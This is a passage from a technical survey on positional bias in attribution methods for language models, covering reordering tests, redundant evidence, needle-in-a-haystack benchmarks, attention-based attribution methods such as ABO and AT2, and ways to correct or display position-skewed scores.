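In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) tested models with learned position vectors on the same sentences, but numbered the positions from, say, 101 instead of 1. RoBERTa could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones well, but BART, GPT-2 and OPT became much worse at it. GPT-2 predicted the words best with the usual numbering for more than 70% of the sentences.

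Even after fine-tuning, all the models Sinha and colleagues tested, including RoBERTa, performed worse when the text started at a different position from the one used in fine-tuning. But they shifted the text by 100 to 300 positions, so deleting a single sentence should matter much less.

With rotary encoding, shifting every token by the same amount has no effect, but deleting tokens brings the text on either side of the gap closer together, and deleting the opening brings the remaining text closer to [CLS]. With learned position vectors, keeping the remaining tokens' original position numbers avoids the shift, although the resulting gap in the numbering is unusual.

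### Reordering can change the meaning

Rotating the content only makes sense if the right answer stays the same. How often it does depends on the task, as Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found with classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They took texts that the models had classified correctly and changed the word order of one sentence in each. The table shows how many predictions were still correct, where guessing would give 50%:

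| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

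A positional test that moves words would be useless for a grammar model, which should change its answer when the words are in the wrong order. The test is more reasonable for a sentiment model, especially if one moves whole sentences that don't refer to each other.

Pham and colleagues also compared LIME's word scores before and after shuffling, using RoBERTa. The average size of a score fell by 0.036 for CoLA and 0.019 for RTE, but changed by about 0.008 for the other four tasks. This suggests a word can keep a similar score when its position changes. However, the comparison included only texts that RoBERTa had classified correctly in all five shuffles, which probably makes the scores look more stable than they are.

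It is safer to ask people whether the same label still fits a reordered text than to discard every text whose prediction changes. A model with a strong positional bias would also change its predictions after reordering, so discarding those texts would remove the most informative cases.

### Redundant evidence hides effects

Masking one segment at a time can miss important evidence that appears more than once. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two parts of a model's input play the same role and either alone would be enough. Removing one has no effect because the other remains, so both get a score of zero.

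Take a review with praise in the first and last sentences and a neutral sentence between them. The model outputs 1 if it finds any praise and 0 otherwise:

| Measurement | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when masking only this sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output when keeping only this sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Kamp and colleagues' texts with three causal sentences have this problem, and news stories may have it too. If the body of a story repeats the information in the opening, masking the opening will barely change the model's output. A high score for the opening will then look like a bias in the method, even if the model relied on the opening.

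Shapley values give credit to both copies, and they are practical to compute for a few segments. Three segments need eight versions of the text, and ten need 1,024. To test explanations, Madsen and colleagues instead mask the most important tokens, recalculate the scores on what remains, and repeat, so that a second copy can rise in the ranking once the first is gone.

### A sliding window over four decoders

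Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (January 2026) come close to carrying out the first two steps in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They moved a ten-word window through a text, one word at a time, and had a decoder predict the next word after each window. They left out words near the ends of the text, so every remaining word stood once in each of the ten positions.

They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which use learned position vectors, and Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, which use rotary encoding. To score the positions, they used layer conductance, which applies the idea of integrated gradients to the hidden embeddings. For position $s$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

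$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \lambda}\,d\lambda$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from all-zero embeddings to the actual text. The first factor measures how sensitive the prediction $f$ is to entry $d$ of the hidden embedding, and the second measures how fast that entry changes. Rahimi and colleagues made the scores in each window add up to 1 and averaged them by position.

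The texts were two stories, three Wikipedia articles, three scientific abstracts and a copy of one of the stories with all its words scrambled. In every layer of every model, the position profiles for different texts correlated above 0.99, even with the scrambled story.

The profiles mostly favoured the end of the window. In the early layers, the last two words received about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% for an even spread. This share grew with depth until, in the final layer, the last word received almost everything. The preference for the first two words was weak. Their share was above 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, consistently low in Phi-2, and smaller in later layers. Windows of 50 words gave similar results, with a deeper dip in the middle.

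Part of the growth towards the end arises because decoders predict the next word from the last position. This creates a spike there in the final layer, like the one at position 0 in a [CLS] classifier. The rise in the layers below may also reflect information moving to the last position, not only a preference for the last words.

The profiles' stability under scrambling shows that they don't come from the content or grammar of the texts. Rahimi and colleagues also take it as evidence that the patterns are "robust rather than method-specific", though they add that other methods may capture different aspects. But a method that added the same bonus to the same position in every text would produce equally stable profiles, so stability doesn't show whether the profiles come from the model or the method.

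The correlations are also weak evidence about early positions. When one position scores far higher than the rest, it largely determines the correlation, so the small rise in scores at the start could change considerably without lowering the correlation much. To tell whether the model or the method favours early tokens, one would need to mask each position in the same windows and compare the effects with the conductance scores.

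### A needle in a haystack

Another approach is to build prompts in which most of the text should not affect the answer. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented such a test for decoders. Each prompt began with general instructions, followed by a long irrelevant passage containing one secret message, such as the password to an imaginary zone. The prompt ended with a question about the message.

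After checking that the model answered correctly, Zhang and colleagues scored every input token for its contribution to the answer. They then calculated the hit ratio:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of instructions} + \text{secret message} + \text{question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

A perfect method would have a hit ratio of 100%. The table shows averages over different message locations. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from samples, AtMan measures the effect of suppressing attention to a token, and AT2 learns from deletion experiments how much weight to give each attention head. The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO).

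| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
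| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

With 10,000 tokens, every existing method in the test gave over 90% of its total score to irrelevant text. This result covers Mistral and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but not LLaMA-2, whose tests stopped at 4,000 tokens. In an example heat map for AT2, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

The drop with length looks worse than it is, because small scores on irrelevant tokens add up over a long text. Suppose a method gives each of 72 relevant tokens a score of 10 and every other token a score of 1. Its hit ratio is 44% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 7% in a prompt of 10,000, although the relevant tokens stand out just as clearly in both. AT2's hit ratio on Mistral was 2.8 times what equal scores for all tokens would give at 1,000 tokens, and 7.8 times at 10,000. The message might therefore still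 be easy to see on a heat map.

An earlier test avoids this dilution by looking only at the highest-scoring tokens. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) hid a passkey at eleven depths in texts of three lengths and checked whether the top tokens were part of it. Their version of layer-wise relevance propagation located the passkey accurately. However, they tested Mamba, a kind of language model that doesn't use attention, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

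Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also point out that a model may use irrelevant text and still answer correctly. The hit ratio nevertheless counts all scores on the irrelevant passage as errors. A correct answer shows that the model found the message, but doesn't rule out influence from the other text. Masking parts of the passage and measuring the effect would show whether they influenced the answer.

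### Spill onto irrelevant text and onto early text

The hit ratio measures how much of the score falls on irrelevant text, not whether the score is biased towards early text. The instructions come at the very start of the prompt and count as relevant, so a method that always gave its whole score to the first token would get a perfect hit ratio. So would a method that always gave it to the last token, which belongs to the question.

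The same prompts could still provide a good test of positional bias. If masking the irrelevant passage doesn't change the model's output, the passage's tokens should all score about zero. Averaging their scores by position would then show whether the method favours some positions, as long as different parts of the passage appeared at each position. Zhang and colleagues published only averages over the whole prompt.

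In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which misplaced scores always fall on early text. Each input starts with an irrelevant story excerpt, followed by a scientific passage that contains the answer to a question. They subtract the story's share of the attribution from the evidence's share, so a negative result means the story received more.

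Across four decoders, integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, and attention rollout between −0.39 and −0.52. The rollout result fits Abnar and Zuidema's warning that the method favours early tokens in decoders. But the scientific evidence always came after the story, so a method that favoured stories over science regardless of position would have scored just as badly. Swapping the two passages would show whether position mattered.

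The positive scores in this test are harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues define the measure as a difference between shares of a total of 1, so it can't exceed 1, yet they report values from 4.25 to 5.10 for their own method.

### Which of three messages does the model believe?

Zhang and colleagues also found a positional preference in the models themselves. They put three contradictory messages in one prompt, giving the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", with irrelevant text between them. The models consistently answered with whichever password came first. A faithful attribution method should therefore give the first message a high score, even though the prompt gives no reason to trust it more than the others.

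They then changed the models' attention directly by adding a constant to the attention scores of the tokens in the second message, before softmax turned the scores into weights. As they increased the constant, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the answer eventually switched. So giving the second message more attention was enough to overcome the preference for the first.

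### Attention Bias Optimization

This experiment led Zhang and colleagues to their own attribution method. ABO gives each input token $i$ an adjustable number $b_i$, which it adds to that token's attention score in every head and layer. If two tokens would have received equal attention, setting $b_i = 1$ for one of them changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.73 and 0.27. ABO then searches for the values that minimize

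$$-\log p_b(y \mid x) + \beta\sum_i \sigma(b_i)$$

The first term is small when the adjusted model gives the output token $y$ a high probability. In the second term, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each $b_i$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly ABO penalizes large values. ABO aims to raise attention only where doing so makes $y$ more probable. The search takes 50 to 200 steps for each explanation, and the resulting values are the attribution scores.

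ABO had the highest hit ratio at every length and on all three models, although at 10,000 tokens it still gave about 85% of its score to irrelevant text. It also did best in a pruning test, which doesn't require deciding in advance which text is relevant. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and checked whether the model could still answer questions. With 5% of the tokens left, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% correctly using ABO's scores and 36.2% using AT2's. With half of the tokens left, the difference was only half a percentage point.

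ABO's scores indicate where extra attention would make the answer more likely, which isn't necessarily where the answer came from. Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word. When they selected the overlooked words by hand and increased the attention to them, the model solved 45. Extra attention to a word can therefore have a strong effect even if the word had little influence on the original answer.

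The search can also lower the penalty without focusing on fewer tokens, by reducing every $b_i$ by the same amount. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. The scores may therefore depend partly on when the search stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs.

It is also unknown whether ABO reduces positional bias. Its higher hit ratios could come from less spill throughout the passage, or from higher scores for the instructions at the start and the question at the end.

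## How can the distortion be corrected?

The right correction depends on how the attribution scores compare with the measured effects. The model needs to change if it gives early text too much weight, but if the attribution method inflates the scores for early text, only the scores need correcting.

### Training the model to use later text

Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification*, studied models that label every word in a text, for example as part of a person's name or as a verb. They repeated each test sentence up to ten times in a row and scored the labels on each copy separately. The models did worse on later copies, with average drops of 3% to 9%.

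One possible reason is the training data. In CoNLL03, a dataset of news text, 80% of sentences have 25 words or fewer, and more than half of people's names appear within the first five words. A BERT model trained on it correctly labelled "Bitar" as a person, but changed the label to "organisation" when another sentence came first.

Ben Amor and colleagues tried two changes to BERT's training:

- **Random Position Perturbation** adds the same random number to the position of every word in a training sentence, so that BERT practises the task with many different position vectors.
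- **Context Perturbation** joins several training sentences into one input, in random orders.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100:

| Dataset | Single sentence, ordinary training | Tenth copy, ordinary training | Tenth copy, Context Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 (names) | 90.7 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| OntoNotes (names) | 83.9 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| English Web Treebank (parts of speech) | 95.7 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
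| TweeBank (parts of speech) | 78.6 | 74.4 | 78.1 |

Context Perturbation removed most of the drop on three datasets and none of it on OntoNotes. It also trains the model on long inputs, so the gain may come from length as much as position. Random Position Perturbation changes only the position numbering, and it still raised the score for the tenth copy on CoNLL03 to 89.6. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from poorly trained position vectors. In a rotary encoder, the same shift would change only the distance between the words and [CLS], so it might have much less effect.

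In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) changed the captions used in training. Long-CLIP trains on each picture's full caption and, separately, on the caption's first sentence, which is usually a summary. The model can match most pictures to their captions from that sentence, so training does little to make it use the rest. Their version, DeBias-CLIP, keeps the full caption but replaces the separate summary with a random selection of the other sentences, placed after a random amount of padding.

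They then swapped the first and fourth sentences of test captions and measured how much less often the model found the right picture. They also tested two changes to the encoder's design:

| Model | Drop after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Smaller image encoder** | |
| Long-CLIP, retrained with its usual pooling | 10.4 |
| Long-CLIP, retrained with average pooling | 11.0 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 3.5 |
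| **Larger image encoder** | |
| Long-CLIP | 8.7 |
| TULIP (rotary encoding) | 7.3 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 2.0 |

Average pooling didn't help, and the model with rotary encoding was only slightly less sensitive to the swap. Changing the training captions helped far more and didn't hurt accuracy on short captions. Most of the improvement in long-caption accuracy came from dropping the separate summary, although that comparison didn't measure sensitivity to order.

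Some positional bias remained when Lavoie and colleagues applied their training to SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP. The swap still caused drops of 6.1 and 6.5 points. Neither model has a causal mask in its text encoder, so causal masking can't be the reason.

Training on evenly spread evidence is based on the assumption that position shouldn't matter for the task. If openings are more informative in the texts the model will process, this training can lower its accuracy, as it did on FEVER in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Changing a trained model's attention can also lower its performance on early content. In *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) found that fully equalising the pooling token's attention in half of mGTE's layers lowered the model's search score for early content from 87.2 to 79.4 and raised the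 score for late content only from 72.2 to 74.2.

Neither Ben Amor and colleagues nor Lavoie and colleagues measured attribution scores before and after the change, but Lavoie and colleagues did compare attention. In the last layer, the output token's attention declined steadily after about the first ten positions in Long-CLIP and was much flatter in DeBias-CLIP. The earliest tokens still got more attention in both models, even after the swap moved the summary.

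Comparing attribution scores before and after retraining would also be a good test of the attribution method. If retraining greatly reduces the model's dependence on early text but the scores stay just as skewed toward early tokens, the method is probably adding its own bias. The comparison should include more than one method. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained language models so that their answers and their written explanations drew on the same parts of the prompt. The improvement carried over to new subjects but not from one type of attribution method to another.

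### Leaving out special tokens

The simplest correction to the scores is to drop [CLS], [SEP] and similar tokens, as Kamp and colleagues did after computing their attributions. Rescaling the remaining scores could not affect their results, because they compared only the top-scoring tokens, but it can matter a great deal for a position profile.

Suppose the scores in each of two texts add up to 1. In the last two columns, we drop the special tokens first and then rescale the words' scores to add up to 1:

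| | Special tokens | First word | Last word | First word, rescaled | Last word, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Text B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without rescaling, the last word appears to matter almost twice as much as the first, but rescaling makes the profile even. It multiplies the scores in text A by 5 and those in text B by only 1.25, without changing the ratio between the words within each text. Both texts then count equally in the average, even though the words in text A received only a fifth of the total. Reporting the special tokens' share separately would preserve this information.

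Methods that remove tokens can also keep special tokens in place throughout and score only the other tokens. This can give different results from scoring every token and then dropping the special tokens' scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both a certain word and [SEP] are present, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values give each of them 0.5, so the word still has 0.5 after [SEP]'s score is dropped. If [SEP] stays in place and only the word is scored, the word gets 1. Since real inputs always contain [SEP], most users probably want the second number.

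All of this assumes that special tokens contribute nothing worth explaining. There is some support for this assumption in the case of attention maps. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], but that changing this attention slightly would barely affect the output. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) objects that conclusions drawn only from attention between words are not warranted if attention to special tokens matters to the model's predictions. Vast and colleagues' study of rerankers suggests that it sometimes does.

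Broader filters are more likely to hide tokens that affect the prediction. Admoni and colleagues also leave out punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise, but an exclamation mark can affect a sentiment prediction. A filter that removed message headers would have hidden the main fault of the newsgroup classifier described in the first section.

Dropping special tokens also does nothing about ordinary words at the start of a text, which can become attention sinks too.

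### Averaging over different orders

Another option is to put the segments of a text in several orders, explain each version, and average the scores that each segment receives:

$$\bar{R}_m = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} R_m(\pi)$$

Here $R_m(\pi)$ is the score of segment $m$ when the text is in order $\pi$, and $\Pi$ is the set of orders. If every segment appears in every position equally often, a bonus for a particular position raises every segment's average score by the same amount.

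Partition SHAP, with its grouping of tokens, shows this working well. Take the earlier model that outputs 1 if it finds at least one of three equally strong sentences. If Partition SHAP groups whichever two sentences come first, the scores are:

| Order | Sentence A | Sentence B | Sentence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| BCA | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CAB | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
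| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The averages equal the ordinary Shapley values, so the preference for the last sentence is gone.

A different model might give half its weight to whichever sentence comes first and a quarter to each of the others. For the order ABC, the correct scores are then 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Averaging over the three orders again gives 0.33 for each sentence. This average accurately describes how the model treats the sentences across all three orders, but it doesn't show that A had twice the influence of B or C in ABC, the order the user asked about.

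Averaging scores across different input orders is safe only if the order doesn't affect the model's output, which one can check by comparing the outputs. Even then, some methods don't need averaging. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves that, for models whose output stays the same when the input is reordered, scores from replacing one feature at a time move with the features, as long as reordering doesn't change the replacement values either. Masking each segment with the same token meets this condition if the segments are equally long. Averaging is most useful for methods like Partition SHAP, whose procedure depends on the positions of the features.

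The text must keep its meaning when its segments are reordered, which rules out many narratives and arguments. Rotating the segments takes a moderate amount of computation, since ten segments need only ten explanations. Using every possible order of ten segments would require more than three million.

### Subtracting a position profile

A correction that takes less computation is to measure the average attribution each position receives and subtract it. Researchers have done this with attention in decoders to find relevant documents. *Found in the Middle* (2024) moves a dummy document through the positions in a prompt and records how much attention it gets in each. It then subtracts these values from the attention real documents receive in the same positions. In its two sets of results, ranking documents by the corrected attention raised the score from 0.36 to 0.74 and from 0.21 to 0.68.

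*Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) keeps the documents in place and replaces the query with "N/A". It then subtracts the attention each token gets with "N/A" from the attention it gets with the real query. This also removes a preference for punctuation and other meaningless tokens.

Subtraction makes sense for this purpose because a relevant document is equally relevant regardless of its position. An explanation, however, should be faithful to the model, including its faults.

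Consider a model that decides whether a customer's message is urgent. It reads three sentences and gives them weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21 according to their position. It flags the message if the output is above 0.30. Only one sentence in the message is urgent, and the attribution method is perfectly faithful. We measure the profile by putting the urgent sentence in each position, then subtract each position's excess over the average of 0.33:

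| | Output | Flagged? | Faithful score of the urgent sentence | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent sentence first | 0.48 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Urgent sentence last | 0.21 | No | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The model misses the message when the urgent sentence comes last because, as the faithful scores show, the sentence then has less than half the influence it would have at the start. After subtraction, the sentence's score is the same in both places, so a user could not tell from the scores that position caused the mistake. The correction also gives a neutral opening sentence a score of −0.15, although that sentence has no effect on the output.

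Models A and B from the previous section show when subtraction helps. They had the same scores, but only model B really relied on the first position:

| Share of the total | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, both models | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Scores after subtracting the profile | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Measured effects, model A | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Measured effects, model B | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

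Subtraction reduces the error at the first position from 0.14 to 0.03 for model A but increases it from 0.02 to 0.15 for model B.

A better rule would subtract only the gap between the scores and the measured effects, which at the first position is 0.14 for model A and 0.02 for model B. This still assumes that the attribution method adds the same amount in every text, which is doubtful because vanilla gradient's preference in ModernBERT depended on the punctuation. Using a profile measured on one kind of text to correct another could therefore add a new distortion.

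### Learning which attention heads to trust

The remaining approach uses measured effects to build the scores in the first place. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the fact that some attention heads follow the content that matters and others don't. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a piece of text $s$ by the weighted sum of the attention it receives:

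$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell}\;\sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficients are learned only once, by running the model on 2,000 examples, 32 times each, with a random half of the text hidden each time. The chosen coefficients are those whose scores best predict how hiding text changes the probability of the model's answer. This takes 64,000 runs, but explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas Attention Bias Optimization needs a new search for each answer.

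A small example shows how this could correct an early preference. One head uses the first token as a sink, and another finds the relevant word at the end:

| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink head | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Content head | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of both heads | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| AT2, coefficients 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

AT2 can learn to ignore the sink head if hiding the first token never changes the answer, but should keep the high score if it does. Unlike subtraction, AT2 does not assume that positions should be equal.

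Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three decoders with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. AT2 predicted the effects of hiding text better than average attention or gradients, and about as well as a method that runs many deletions for every new example. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task.

AT2's main assumption is that one coefficient per head is enough. This fails for a head with two behaviors, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Any coefficient that credits this head when it is active also credits the first token whenever the head is inactive.

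AT2 blocks attention to text instead of deleting it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. It still has deletion's other weaknesses, including unnatural inputs and effects hidden by redundant evidence.

Nobody has published AT2's position profile, or results for a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder could be harder because its upper layers mix information. AT2 could give more weight to heads in lower layers, but it can't trace where the mixed information came from.

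### What readers make of the scores

Readers can misjudge even a correct score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews with words shaded in red. They rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so nothing about a word except its shade should have affected its rating.

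Shading had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters and were lower in long sentences. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, which suggests that people relied partly on their own view of what should matter. Participants also compared words with each other. One explained that a word had the third-darkest of four shades, "so that's why I chose 3".

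Because readers judge shades relative to one another, an inflated score that makes the first word too dark may lead them to underrate every other word, even if those words have the right shade.

Readers may misjudge the word next to a darkly shaded one the most. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study with 100 participants, found that a word's rating depended on the shading of its neighbours. With random shades, a dark word on the left raised the rating of the next word if the two formed a phrase, like "New York", and lowered it if they were unrelated. The pattern was somewhat different with real SHAP scores.

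There is little evidence that readers also favor early words. Word position had a significant effect in a German version of the first study, but not in either of its English versions or in the follow-up's experiment with random shades.

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to help readers. The first adjusted the shades to compensate for the errors that a statistical model predicted. This stopped ratings from drifting over the course of the experiment, but it replaced one distortion from word length with another. The second showed the scores as bars above the words, which removed the effect of word length. Neither fixed most of the other distortions. Bars have the advantage of showing the attribution method's original scores, which adjusted shades no longer do.

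The same argument supports displaying a positional preference rather than silently correcting it. A bar chart beside the heat map could show the average score and the measured effect at each position. For model A, a caption might read: "Across our test texts, the first sentence receives 50% of the score but accounts for 36% of the measured effect." For model B, the measured effect would be 48%, so the reader would know to worry about the model rather than the scores. No user study has yet tested such a display.

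A chart should show results from several methods, ideally including one based on gradients and one based on removing text. A reader who saw only vanilla gradient's profile for ModernBERT on full stops and commas would blame the model, but seeing LIME's profile beside it would give them a reason to measure the effects before doing so.
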